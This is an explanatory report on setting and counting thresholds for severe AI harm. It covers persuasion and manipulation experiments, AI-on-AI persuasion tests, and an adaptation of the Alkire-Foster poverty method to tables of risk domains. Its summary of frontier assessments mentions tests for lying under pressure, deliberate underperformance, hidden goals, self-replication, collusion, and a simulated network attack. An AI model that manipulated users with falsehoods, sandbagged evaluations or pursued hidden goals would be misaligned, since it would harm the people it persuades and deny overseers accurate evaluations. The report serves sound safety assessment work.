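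| Human persuaders | Change in opinion compared with control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random lay people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Lay people selected by tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

AI moved opinion by about 13 points. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to humans, depending on which group they talked to.

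Much of the advantage seems to come from volume. AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held AI to similar lengths and speeds, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. A developer could apply the same limits as a safeguard, but users who want long answers would object, and anyone running an open-weight model could remove the limits.

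More worryingly, inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart. The correlation between the share of false claims and participants' sense that their partner had lied was only 0.05. This association comes from conversations that mixed true and false claims, not from a trial of deliberate lying. Even so, it suggests that relying on falsehoods would not make a campaign much less persuasive.

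In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with fundraisers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children. Participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the fundraisers raised it by 6.6 pence. So AI can change behaviour, at least when the stakes are low. But greater persuasive skill need not mean greater harm, since here it raised more money for a children's charity.

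The effects had mostly faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the opinion experiments. Among the 2,782 who answered, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 points to 0.4. About four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, neither AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation. The team did not preregister the follow-up (publish its plan in advance). Nobody knows whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect.

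These experiments show that an organisation that runs persuasion by text could probably get better results by replacing its best staff with AI. The experiments are much weaker evidence about severe harm, because the participants were paid volunteers who gave a stranger their attention for a quarter of an hour. Political campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly already use AI for two-way conversations, but they still have to find people who will reply.

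Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested manipulation more directly, in nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants made decisions about public policy, investments or food supplements after either talking to the model or reading cards that favoured one side. The researchers gave the model a hidden goal and told it to use manipulative tactics with one group and not to deceive anyone with another. To measure behaviour, they asked participants for a commitment, such as signing a petition or consulting an adviser, and then for some of their bonus money.

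| Subject | Effect on beliefs compared with cards | Effect on commitments | Effect on spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Greater | Greater | No clear difference |
| Finance | Greater | No clear difference | Greater |
| Health | Mixed | No clear difference | No clear difference |

The model would seem fairly harmless under a threshold based on health alone, but a threshold based on finance would give a quite different result. Results in India also differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons.

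More manipulation also did not reliably mean more influence. On public policy, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic, such as an appeal to fear or guilt, when the researchers asked for them, compared with 8.8% when they did not. The two versions were about equally persuasive. A developer that set a threshold for how often a model uses manipulative tactics would therefore not be measuring whether those tactics work. Akbulut and colleagues hold that manipulation wrongs people even when it fails, and if so, frequency still matters. The studies could not show severe harm because, for ethical reasons, they used fictitious supplements and investment funds.

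Google has applied the same approach to a release decision. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a study of 610 people in which Gemini 3 Pro outperformed the cards on most measures but did not do significantly better than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google sets alert thresholds below its main threshold as a warning. The results did not come near the alert thresholds, and Google concluded that the model had not reached the main one. The report gives no figures for these thresholds. A study of this size would also miss many real differences between models. Even with 421 people per model, a study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about ten percentage points in an outcome that about half of them showed.

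### Tests of AI on AI

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) assigns models to zones. A model in the green zone is suitable for routine release. A model that crosses a yellow line needs stronger safeguards and controlled release, and if it crosses a red line, the developer must suspend development or release. The lab evaluated 18 models and placed most in the yellow zone for persuasion because they could influence people effectively. None crossed a red line. In the lab's experiments with people on nine controversial topics, more capable models were generally more persuasive.

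*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated the work with ten newer models, which tried to persuade another AI model rather than people. In one test, they tried to reverse the listener's attitude and succeeded in 82.2% to 98.8% of conversations, depending on the model. In the other, they tried to manipulate a vote, with success rates from 65.3% to 94.4%.

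The attitude test counts any movement in the intended direction as a success, however small, so its percentages can sound more alarming than they are. The two tests also rank the models differently. Doubao-Seed-1.8 had the lowest success rate at reversing attitudes and the highest at manipulating votes. If an assessor set the threshold at 90%, seven of the ten models would cross it on the attitude test and three on the voting test. Only Gemini 3 Pro and Seed-OSS-36B would cross it on both.

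The scores depend on the listener as well as the persuader. Liu and colleagues retrained a small Qwen model to resist persuasion, and its average change in opinion fell from 3.56 to 1.34 against the same persuaders. They attribute the original weakness to training that rewards models for agreeing with users. The tests are therefore useful for judging whether one AI system could sway another that makes decisions on somebody's behalf, but they provide little evidence of how far the same system could sway the public.

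### Ways to proceed without an agreed line

One easily understood threshold would classify a system's persuasive ability as severe once it moves opinion further than the best human persuaders do. Current models already meet that standard in text conversations. The assessor still has to choose which humans to compare against, and the table of human persuaders above gives possible thresholds from 4.7 to 9.7 points. Outperforming experts is a reasonable trigger for closer attention, but it is a poor definition of severe harm, mainly because it ignores reach. A system no better than an average canvasser could have more influence than a champion debater if it talked to ten million people. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that exposure to digital content varies far more than its persuasiveness does, so reach may matter more than skill.

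Where no threshold is agreed, a developer has reason to set two lines, as Shanghai AI Lab does: an early-warning line and a stop line. The developer can set the early-warning line from laboratory results alone, because setting it too low leads only to some unnecessary safeguards and further testing. The stop line needs an argument about harm in the world. For persuasion, that might mean evidence that a system had changed important decisions on a large scale, or that its effects lasted and grew with repeated use. Having two lines lets a developer act while people still disagree about severity.

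To place the stop line, an assessor could ask experts. Each would read the same description of the system, its users and its safeguards, and privately name the smallest lasting change in opinion that they would call severe. They would then see one another's reasons and could revise their answers. The experts should include political scientists and psychologists, as they did when Akbulut and colleagues chose which manipulative tactics to track. Suppose ten experts answer 0.5, 1, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 5, 5 and 10 points. The median is 2.5, but reporting only the median would hide the twentyfold difference between the lowest and highest answers. The experts also have no past catastrophes against which to check their judgement.

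The assessor can instead keep the whole range of thresholds and report which ones the system crosses. If it crosses all of them, or none, the disagreement makes no difference to the result.

Graded membership replaces the single line with a scale. The idea comes from fuzzy set theory, a branch of mathematics for categories without sharp edges, and statisticians have used it to measure poverty. The assessor chooses a lower point *l*, at or below which an effect is clearly not severe, and an upper point *u*, at or above which it clearly is. For a score *x* between them:

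degree of severity = (*x* − *l*) ÷ (*u* − *l*)

The degree runs from 0 to 1. This avoids treating a score of 4.9 as harmless and a score of 5.1 as severe, but choosing the end points still takes judgement. Readers can also easily mistake a degree of 0.4 for a 40% chance of severe harm.

Some results should stay undetermined. Google already has a similar category, "cannot rule out", for models that may have reached a threshold according to its evidence, and it applies safeguards accordingly. An entry for persuasion should also say why the result is undetermined, since a larger experiment could resolve the uncertainty if the first was too small, but not if experts disagree about what is severe.

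### A worked example

Suppose a single system produced the lasting effect that Hackenburg and colleagues found, 1.9 points on the 100-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). Their figure combines several models, so it could not go into an exposure table as the result for any one model. The thresholds below are illustrative, and no developer or regulator has adopted them.

One assessor argues that any lasting effect is severe, because the system is cheap to run and could talk to tens of millions of people. The system crosses this threshold, since the whole interval lies above zero. Another argues that only a lasting change of at least 5 points would stand out from the ordinary movement of public opinion. The whole interval lies below 5, so the system does not meet that threshold. A third prefers 2 points. The estimate is just under 2, but the interval includes values on both sides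 of it, so the result is undetermined.

| Threshold for a lasting effect | Result |
|---|---|
| Below 0.4 points | Crossed |
| 0.4 to 3.3 points | Undetermined |
| Above 3.3 points | Not crossed |

If the graded scale runs from 0 to 5, the degree of severity is 1.9 ÷ 5, or 0.38. The confidence interval gives a range from 0.08 to 0.66. Alternatively, the assessor could use the share of the ten hypothetical experts who named a threshold below 1.9. Four did, so the degree would be 0.4.

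The entry in the exposure table might read: "Persuasion: undetermined, because assessors disagree about severity. The threshold is crossed if any lasting effect counts as severe, but not if it is set at 5 points. The effect was 1.9 points (0.4 to 3.3) five to ten months after a text conversation, compared with a non-political chat. The participants were paid volunteers." Readers can find the result for the threshold they favour and see that it comes from volunteers rather than the general public.

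Assessors also need to agree when to measure. The effect immediately after the conversation was 12.9 points, which would cross all three thresholds. The delay before the second measurement matters more than whether the threshold is 2 points or 5. An assessor who chose the delay after seeing the results could get almost any answer, so assessors should fix the delay in advance, along with the thresholds.

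### Whether to leave the domain out

One could object that a joint assessment should exclude any domain without an agreed threshold. If assessors can choose the threshold themselves, their choice may determine whether a system looks dangerous or safe. A doubtful finding on persuasion could also distract from much firmer evidence about cyber offence or biology. Leaving persuasion out until it is better defined would limit the assessment to domains where it is reasonably clear what counts as crossing the threshold.

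But leaving persuasion out also affects the result. Suppose one system has severe exposure in cyber offence alone, and another in cyber offence and persuasion. Without a column for persuasion, each system has a count of one. This has the same effect as scoring every system zero for persuasion, or setting a threshold too high for any system to cross, and readers may not notice that anyone made that choice.

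The objection is right that weak evidence should not count as crossing a threshold. Marking a domain "undetermined" avoids this without treating the system as safe, although it makes the count less precise. Assessors can also report results with and without persuasion, so that readers can see whether including the disputed domain changes the result. If every system is marked undetermined, the column will not help anyone choose between them, but it will show regulators and developers where they need a better test or an agreed threshold.

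The same reasoning could justify adding a column for every imaginable harm, and most of those columns would remain permanently undetermined. A sensible limit would be to include a domain only if it has a plausible route to severe harm and at least one test could change its entry. Persuasion meets both conditions. The experiments already measure changes in belief and behaviour, and longer studies with repeated conversations could show whether those changes last.

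## Counting the domains in which a system crosses its thresholds

Leaving persuasion out of an exposure table, or marking it "undetermined", changes how many thresholds a system appears to cross. Whether the overall verdict also changes depends on the rule for deriving it from a row of the table.

### Union, intersection and the rules between them

Under a k-of-d rule, a system qualifies if it crosses the domain threshold in at least *k* of the *d* domains, where *k* is the count threshold. Setting *k* to 1 gives the union rule, under which crossing the threshold in any domain is enough. Setting *k* to *d* gives the intersection rule, which requires crossing it in every domain. Joint exposure corresponds to *k* = 2.

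The union and intersection rules become less useful as the number of domains grows. Alkire and Foster (2011), in *Understandings and Misunderstandings of Multidimensional Poverty Measurement*, cite a study of India that used ten dimensions of poverty. The union rule classed 97% of the population as poor, and the intersection rule 0.1%. AI systems would show the same pattern. If a system had a 20% chance of crossing each threshold, independently of the others, it would have a 59% chance of crossing at least one of four thresholds and an 89% chance of crossing at least one of ten.

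Some AI evaluators already use a union rule. In *No-Harm-Jury* (Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa, 2026), a language model answered medical questions, and five models, including the one that wrote the answers, scored each answer from 0 to 1 for seven kinds of harm. An answer counted as critical if the median score for any kind of harm reached 0.4. Of 902 answers to one set of exam questions, 121 (13.4%) were critical. Informational harm, such as a factual error or invented evidence, triggered most of these verdicts, so the percentage mainly reflects that one kind of harm. The framework judges individual answers and does not count the domains in which a system poses severe harm.

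The right value of *k* depends on the purpose. *Counting and Multidimensional Poverty Measurement* (Alkire and Foster, 2009) suggests the union rule when every deprivation is a terrible human rights abuse and the data are highly reliable. Thresholds for severe harm are meant to mark something comparably serious, so the union rule is the natural choice for deciding whether a system needs strong safeguards at all. A higher *k* is better for finding systems in which one failure, such as the theft of the weights, would release several dangerous capabilities.

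A regulator could also choose *k* to fit its budget. If it could afford detailed audits of only five systems, it could raise *k* until about five qualified. Alkire and Foster describe the same approach for anti-poverty programmes with limited places. But a system just below the cutoff could still be very dangerous in one domain, so the regulator shouldn't describe it as safe.

### The Alkire–Foster method

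Poverty researchers used intermediate rules before there was a general method for them. A 1985 study of Britain classed people as poor if they had at least three of 26 deprivations, and a 2003 UNICEF report classed children as extremely poor if they had at least two. The economists Sabina Alkire and James Foster later developed a general method with two kinds of cut-off. A cut-off in each dimension determines whether a person is deprived in it, and a cut-off on the number of deprivations determines whether the person is poor.

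The same steps work for an exposure table, with systems in place of people and domains in place of dimensions. This use of the method is illustrative and is not an established practice in AI assessment.

1. For each system and domain, enter 1 if the system crosses the domain threshold and 0 if it doesn't. (In poverty research, falling below the cut-off is what counts. For exposure, it is exceeding it.)
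2. Add up each row to get the system's count.
3. Identify the systems whose count is at least *k*, and replace the entries for all the others with zeros.
4. Calculate three summary figures from the entries that remain.

The summary figures are:

*H* = systems identified ÷ all systems

*A* = average share of domains crossed among the systems identified

*M*₀ = *H* × *A*

*M*₀, which Alkire and Foster call the adjusted headcount ratio, also equals the number of thresholds that the identified systems cross, divided by the total if every system crossed every threshold.

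Here are five invented systems, with all four domains weighted equally.

| System | Cyber offence | Biology | Persuasion | Automated AI research | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| S2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| S3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| S4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| S5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At *k* = 2, the method identifies S1 and S3, so *H* is 2 ÷ 5, or 0.40. S1 crosses half of the thresholds and S3 crosses three quarters, so *A* is 0.625. Multiplying the two gives an *M*₀ of 0.25. Equivalently, S1 and S3 together account for five of the 20 possible threshold crossings across all five systems.

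| Count threshold | Systems identified | *H* | *A* | *M*₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 1 | S1, S2, S3, S4 | 0.80 | 0.4375 | 0.35 |
| *k* = 2 | S1, S3 | 0.40 | 0.625 | 0.25 |
| *k* = 3 | S3 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| *k* = 4 | None | 0 | Undefined | 0 |

*H* is the easiest figure to understand, but it can stay the same when a system gets worse. If an update pushed S1 over the persuasion threshold, *H* at *k* = 2 would stay at 0.40, while *A* would rise to 0.75 and *M*₀ to 0.30.

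*M*₀ can also be broken down by domain. At *k* = 2, two of the five systems are identified and also over the threshold for cyber offence, two for biology, one for persuasion and none for automated AI research. As shares of the five systems, these counts are 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, and their average is 0.25, the value of *M*₀. Cyber offence and biology therefore each account for 40% of *M*₀, and persuasion for 20%.

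The breakdown matters because different situations can produce the same *M*₀. Alkire and Foster compare the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh with the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which both scored 0.39 on a ten-indicator poverty index. Poor nutrition accounted for 21.6% of the total in Madhya Pradesh but 7.2% in the Congo, where children missing school contributed most.

The zeros in step 3 also remove information. At *k* = 2, S2's cyber result and S4's persuasion result disappear, although neither system has become safer. A reader who saw only the breakdown would think two systems crossed the cyber threshold, when three did.

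All of these figures describe a group of systems. For S3 alone, a reader needs only its row, which shows a count of three and the domains involved. *H* and *M*₀ are useful for comparing years or groups of developers.

Even then, the method weights every row equally. This is appropriate when the rows are people, but one AI system may have a hundred million users and another only a few thousand. What counts as one system is also unclear. If the developer of S3 released two slightly altered versions of it with the same results, there would be seven systems, and *H* at *k* = 2 would rise from 0.40 to 0.57. Assessors therefore need a rule for when a new version gets its own row.

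### Checking several values of k

A comparison between groups may depend on *k*. Suppose one developer has four systems that each cross one threshold, and a second has two systems that each cross three and two that cross none. At *k* = 1, *H* is 1.00 for the first developer and 0.50 for the second. At *k* = 2, *H* is zero for the first and still 0.50 for the second, so each developer could choose the value of *k* that made it look better.

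The simplest protection is to report every value. Alkire and Foster did this with 2004 data on 45,884 American adults, using four deprivations: income below the poverty line, fair or poor health, no health insurance and no high school diploma.

| Group | *M*₀ at *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 | *k* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 0.303 | 0.229 | 0.101 | 0.014 |
| African-American | 0.193 | 0.122 | 0.049 | 0.006 |
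| White | 0.102 | 0.050 | 0.015 | 0.001 |

The groups rank in the same order at every *k*, so comparing them doesn't require defending a particular value. When the order changes with *k*, as it does for the two developers, readers need to know.

### Counting with an undetermined entry

Suppose S2's persuasion entry changes from 0 to "undetermined", perhaps because the assessors could not agree on a threshold. S2's count is then either one or two. The assessors calculate the results once with the entry as 0 and once with it as 1.

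| Count threshold | *H* | *A* | *M*₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 1 | 0.80 | 0.4375 to 0.50 | 0.35 to 0.40 |
| *k* = 2 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.583 to 0.625 | 0.25 to 0.35 |
| *k* = 3 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.15 |

The uncertainty about persuasion matters only at *k* = 2, where it determines whether the method identifies S2. Under the union rule, S2 qualifies on its cyber result alone, and at *k* = 3 it cannot qualify even if it crosses the persuasion threshold. An assessor interested in joint exposure therefore has a strong reason to resolve the uncertainty.

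If several entries are undetermined, *H* and *M*₀ are lowest when all of them are treated as 0 and highest when all are treated as 1. This does not hold for *A*, which can fall when an entry changes from 0 to 1. At *k* = 2, *A* is 0.625 if S2 stays below the persuasion threshold and 0.583 if it crosses, because S2 would then join the identified systems with a count of only two and lower their average. An assessor therefore has to try the possible combinations to find the range of *A*.

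Dropping every system with an incomplete row can produce impossible results. Without S2, *H* at *k* = 2 would be two out of four, or 0.50, but for all five systems it can only be 0.40 or 0.60. At *k* = 1 it would be 0.75, although the true figure is 0.80 whatever S2's missing result is.

Missing results also affect the medical evaluation by Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa. Of the 1,000 exam questions in the set mentioned above, 98 produced an empty answer and were excluded from the 13.4% figure. Excluding them is reasonable because there was no text to score, but if the missing answers could have been critical, the rate for all 1,000 questions could be anywhere from 12.1% to 21.9%.

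### Weights

Equal weights make a severe result in persuasion count as much as one in biology. Alkire and Foster relax this assumption by giving each dimension its own weight, with the weights adding up to *d*. A system's count is then the sum of the weights of the domains in which it crosses the threshold, and *k* no longer has to be a whole number.

One of their schemes gives half of the total weight to one dimension and splits the rest equally among the others. With four domains, the favoured domain gets a weight of 2 and the others get two thirds each. At *k* = 2, a system then qualifies by crossing the threshold in the favoured domain alone or in all three of the others. The table uses the original entries and shows the results for the five invented systems under each choice of favoured domain.

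| Domain with half the weight | Systems identified at *k* = 2 | *H* | *M*₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (equal weights) | S1, S3 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Cyber offence | S1, S2, S3 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Biology | S1, S3 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Persuasion | S3, S4 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Automated AI research | S3 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

S3 qualifies under every weighting scheme, so the choice of scheme does not affect its result. S1 crosses the thresholds for both cyber offence and biology but does not qualify when persuasion has half the weight, while S4 qualifies on persuasion alone. *H* is 0.40 both with equal weights and with persuasion favoured, so someone reading only *H* would miss the change.

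The weights also change what the count means. With equal weights, a count of "at least two" means at least two domains. In the scheme that favours cyber offence, S2 reaches a weighted count of 2 from a single domain, so it would be wrong to call S2 jointly exposed. An assessor who wants to measure joint exposure should keep the unweighted count and use weights only for a separate measure of priority.

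Nobody has found a purely technical way to choose weights. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa give informational harm a weight of 0.25 and epistemic harm, which includes promoting pseudoscience, a weight of 0.05. They describe the weights as a synthesis designed by experts and recommend testing them with a formal survey of clinicians and ethicists. Alkire and Foster likewise treat weights as value judgements that should be open to public criticism.

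### Severity levels and extreme results

Developers often define more than one severity level, such as OpenAI's High and Critical. These levels are ordinal, so Critical is worse than High, but nobody has measured how much worse.

Suppose that all the crossings in the invented table are at a level called "high", except that S2 reaches "critical" in cyber offence. An assessor might score the levels and average over the four domains. If high scores 1 and critical scores 3, S2 averages 0.75 and S1 averages 0.50, so S2 looks worse. If critical scores 1.5 instead, S2 averages 0.375 and S1 looks worse. Both scales put critical above high, so the order of the levels is not enough to determine which system is more dangerous.

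The count avoids this problem because it uses only whether each result is above the threshold, so it would be the same under any scale that preserved the order. Alkire and Foster also have versions of their measure that include how far each person falls below a cut-off, but those require meaningful distances between results. The assessor can instead run the count once for each level. At the high level, four of the five systems cross at least one threshold. At the critical level, only S2 does, and it crosses just one. Reporting both counts shows S2's extreme result without assigning it a number.

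In *Measuring the depth of multidimensional poverty with ordinal data*, Flores Tavares (2026) proposes measuring depth from rankings. For AI systems, a system's score would be the share of systems with a less severe result than its own, divided by the same share for the most severe system. In the cyber column, S2 is at the critical level, S1 and S3 are at high, and S4 and S5 cross neither threshold. Four fifths of the systems are less severe than S2 and two fifths are less severe than S1, so S2 scores 1 and S1 scores 0.5.

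The score can be calculated without inventing distances, but it depends on the other systems in the table. Adding two harmless systems would raise S1's score from 0.5 to 0.67, even though S1 had not changed. Flores Tavares therefore explains how to hold the comparison group fixed, which an assessor would need to do before comparing scores from different years.

Averaging raw scores creates a more serious problem, because a good result in one domain can offset a very bad one in another. Suppose exposure runs from 0 to 100, with a threshold of 50 in every domain. One system scores 95 for biology and 10 in each of the other three domains, averaging 31.25. Another scores 35 in all four, averaging 35. The second system ranks as more dangerous by this measure, although it crosses no threshold and the first far exceeds the threshold for biology. In the medical evaluation, Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa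 report a weighted composite alongside the union verdict. An answer that scored 0.8 for informational harm and zero for everything else would have a composite of 0.2, but the union rule would still class it as critical.

Applying thresholds before adding anything up prevents this kind of compensation, but it doesn't make the count sensitive to extremes. At *k* = 2, S2 drops out even though it has the only critical result in the table. Flores Tavares found a similar pattern in Brazilian administrative data, where people with few deprivations could be among the most deprived in those few. A count of domains measures how broad the danger is, so an assessor should always publish the worst level in any domain alongside the count.

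### Domains that overlap

Counting also requires each column to record a different harm, but categories in AI risk often mix harms with causes. "Cyber offence" is a kind of harm, while "misuse" is a cause, in which someone deliberately uses the system to do harm. An attack on a hospital's computers can belong to both categories and so be counted twice.

Suppose an assessor adds a "misuse" column to the invented table. If all the existing crossings involve deliberate use by people, then S1, S2, S3 and S4 also cross the threshold for misuse. Each of their counts rises by one, to 3, 2, 4 and 2. At *k* = 2, *H* doubles from 0.40 to 0.80, and *M*₀ rises from 0.25 to 0.44. S2 now appears to pose severe harm in two domains, but the assessor has found only one dangerous ability and counted it twice.

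The assessor can detect double counting by asking whether crossing one threshold guarantees crossing another by definition. If it does, the two columns should not both count. The cause can still appear in the table, for example as a note that a result concerns deliberate misuse rather than an accident.

Correlation between two domains is a poor test for double counting. Cyber offence and automated AI research both depend on programming, so systems that cross one threshold may often cross the other. But damage to a power grid and a loss of control over the pace of AI development are different harms, and a system that could cause both has joint exposure. An assessor who removed a domain because it correlated with another might remove the overlap that the count is meant to measure.

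Columns in the table can share evidence even when they cover different harms. If the entries for cyber offence and AI research both rest on the same coding test, a fault in that test makes both entries wrong and may make the system appear to cross both thresholds when it doesn't. The table should list the tests that support each entry.

When a domain is subdivided, as in Concordia AI's separate columns for biological and chemical risks, an assessor could instead give each column a weight of one half, so that together they count as one domain. The United Nations-backed Multidimensional Poverty Index similarly gives a third of its weight to living standards and divides that third among six indicators, so that the six do not outweigh the two for health or the two for education.

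Half weights are risky when a single crossing is serious. A system that crossed the biological threshold but not the chemical one would have a count of 0.5, so it would not qualify at *k* = 1. A safer approach is to mark CBRN as crossed if the system crosses either threshold, count it once, and show the separate results underneath.

### The dispute over composite indices

The Multidimensional Poverty Index, launched in 2010, applied the Alkire–Foster method to 104 developing countries and led to a public argument about whether such indices should exist. Martin Ravallion, then the World Bank's director of research, accepted that poverty has many dimensions but objected to adding them up (Ravallion 2010, *Guest Blog*). He compared this to adding "apples and oranges" without knowing their relative price. Market prices provide the weights for adding up a household's consumption, but no prices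 or comparable theory exist for combining malnutrition with years of schooling.

He argued that the weights therefore hide judgements that many people would reject. By his reading, the index gave the death of a child the same total weight as having a dirt floor, cooking with wood and lacking a radio, television, telephone, bicycle or car. He had found a similar problem in the older Human Development Index. By combining income with life expectancy, it implied that an extra year of life was worth very little in poor countries and four to five times average annual income in rich ones.

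Ravallion also objected to the index's data requirements. Showing which deprivations fall on the same household requires taking all the indicators from one survey, even when better data on some of them exist elsewhere. He preferred to measure each dimension separately with the best data available. In a later paper, *On multidimensional indices of poverty*, he asked whether any single index could ever be enough to assess poverty.

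Alkire (2010), in *The co-creator of the UN's new Multidimensional Poverty Index defends her new baby*, answered that the weights were not hidden. The index gives a third to each of health, education and living standards, and anyone who disagrees can recalculate it. She agreed that the weights still needed robustness tests. She also pointed out that prices are difficult to set in practice and that many aspects of poverty have no price. Leaving those aspects out would give them a weight of zero, which is not a neutral choice.

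Her main argument was that separate indicators do not show overlap. They can show that 30% of people are malnourished and 30% of children are out of school, but not whether the same families suffer both. They also count a self-made millionaire who never went to school as deprived, while the index does not if the millionaire lacks nothing else. In their 2011 paper, Alkire and Foster wrote that standard income measures also rest on debatable choices, such as whether to use income or spending and where to draw the poverty line.

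Most of Ravallion's objection to weights applies to *M*₀ for AI systems. Suppose that, in the invented table, S1 stopped crossing the biology threshold and S5 began to cross the persuasion threshold. With *k* = 1 and equal weights, *H* would rise from 0.80 to 1.00, but *M*₀ would stay at 0.35. An official who relied on *M*₀ would conclude that nothing had changed overall, which is defensible only if severe exposure in biology is as bad as severe exposure in persuasion.

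Alkire is right that separate totals cannot reveal overlap, but readers can see the overlap without an index. A survey of methods by Alkire, Foster and colleagues (2015) includes Venn diagrams among the techniques that show how deprivations occur together. Poverty researchers have good reason to condense their data, since nobody can read 45,884 rows. An exposure table for a dozen AI systems and four domains fits on one page, where readers can see every combination. *M*₀ is therefore less useful here than in poverty research, except perhaps for following a large group of systems over many years.

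The objection about data is weaker for AI. A developer can run every test on the same version of its own model, which is much easier than asking one household about its health, schooling and income in a single survey. Outside evaluators may have to test whatever version they can get, so their results for different domains may come from different versions and belong in separate rows.

### What to publish beside a count

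An assessor should publish the whole exposure table and treat the count as a guide to reading it. *Normative Choices in Measurement Design* lists the decisions behind a poverty measure, including its purpose, which particularly influences the rest, the unit it describes, its dimensions, cut-offs and weights, and the final line between poor and not poor. For AI systems, the list would include what decision the count is for, what counts as a separate system, which domains are in the table and why, and who chose each threshold. Assessors should settle these before they see the results because, as the invented systems show, changing *k* or the weights can easily change the answer.

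The assessor should report results for every value of *k*, with a range wherever an entry is undetermined. The assessor should also report the ordinary total for each domain, because the breakdown of *M*₀ leaves out systems below the count threshold. Shares should be accompanied by the number of systems, because if developers released five harmless small models, *H* for the invented table at *k* = 2 would fall from 0.40 to 0.20, although the same two systems would still be jointly exposed. An assessor who uses weights should also report the equal-weight result.

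With S2's persuasion entry undetermined, the summary for the invented systems could read: "Two of the five systems cross the threshold in at least two of the four domains: S1 (cyber offence and biology) and S3 (cyber offence, biology and persuasion). S2 would be a third if it crosses the persuasion threshold, but assessors disagree on whether it does. S2 has the only critical result, in cyber offence. S4 crosses only the persuasion threshold. All results are for a public interface with safety filters. The domains have equal weight, and no result counts in more than one of them."

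## What published assessments of several domains show

Unlike the invented systems, real AI systems rarely have results for every domain. Shanghai AI Laboratory, Concordia AI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, have each tested many models in several domains, and developers classify their own models in system cards. But most published results cover one domain at a time, and few show whether the same model is dangerous in two.

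### Seven areas, three zones and a partial retest

In July 2025, Shanghai AI Lab published results for 18 models in seven areas, using the green, yellow and red zones described earlier for persuasion. To draw the lines, the lab considered who might cause harm, which AI ability they would need and in what setting they would use it. A red line marks an outcome the lab considers intolerable, and a yellow line marks a concrete scenario that could lead to one.

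| Area | What the lab tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Finding hidden text on a protected server; complete attacks without human help | All green |
| Biology and chemistry | Correcting laboratory protocols; hazardous knowledge and willingness to share it | Undetermined: most models might be yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing opinions through dialogue | Most yellow |
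| Deception and scheming | Lying under pressure; deliberately underperforming in tests | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Pursuing a hidden goal while appearing to follow the developer's | All green |
| Self-replication | Installing a working copy of itself on other machines | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Collusion | Several AI agents committing fraud together | No zone |

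No model crossed a red line, so every model has a count of zero at that level. Some models may have crossed the yellow line, which is only an early warning, in more than one area. If most of the 18 models (at least ten) were yellow for persuasion and most were also yellow for biology and chemistry, at least two must have been yellow for both. But the lab could not settle the biology result, so the overlap between those two areas might also be zero. Some reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, were yellow for deception and some for self-replication, but the totals do not show whether they were the same models.

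An area's name can also be a poor guide to what its tests measured. In biology and chemistry, the tests of hazardous knowledge also measured how often a model refused to share it. A knowledgeable model that usually refuses could therefore end up in the same zone as a model that lacks the knowledge but always answers, although only the first would become dangerous if someone defeated its refusals. The test for uncontrolled AI research checked for hidden goals, not research skill. OpenAI's category of AI self-improvement is about capability, so an assessor should not treat the two results as measures of the same thing.

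The lab did not assign collusion a zone because a single model's abilities do not determine the risk, which depends on how several agents interact. Collusion therefore has no obvious place in a table with one row per system.

In February 2026, Liu and colleagues published version 1.5, which covers 13 newer models. They updated five areas: cyber offence, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. They did not retest collusion or biology and chemistry. The 2025 summary table gave a zone for each experiment. The new table lists only the experiments, and the abstract no longer places models in zones.

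The new tests are harder and more varied. Liu and colleagues added 17 complex cyber offence scenarios, for a total of 32 simulated environments. Models solved easy and moderately difficult exercises but failed those that required long planning, and they seldom recovered from their own errors. In the deception tests, models became dishonest on unrelated subjects when only 1% to 5% of the examples in their training data were flawed. In the tests of AI research, agents picked up unsafe habits as they added to their own memory and tools, and explicit safety reminders gave only superficial protection.

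No model appears in both versions, so an assessor cannot complete a row by combining the biology result from 2025 with the cyber result from 2026. The cyber findings also went out of date quickly. Liu and colleagues stopped testing at the end of January 2026, and by April Claude Mythos Preview had completed the whole 32-step network attack in some of its attempts.

### Record scores that may belong to different models

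Concordia AI's platform gives each model a Risk Index in four domains. The index combines a capability score with a safety score, so a high index can reflect strong capabilities, weak safeguards, or both. In the platform's first report, for the third quarter of 2025, the highest index so far had risen over the year by 31% for cyber offence, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control.

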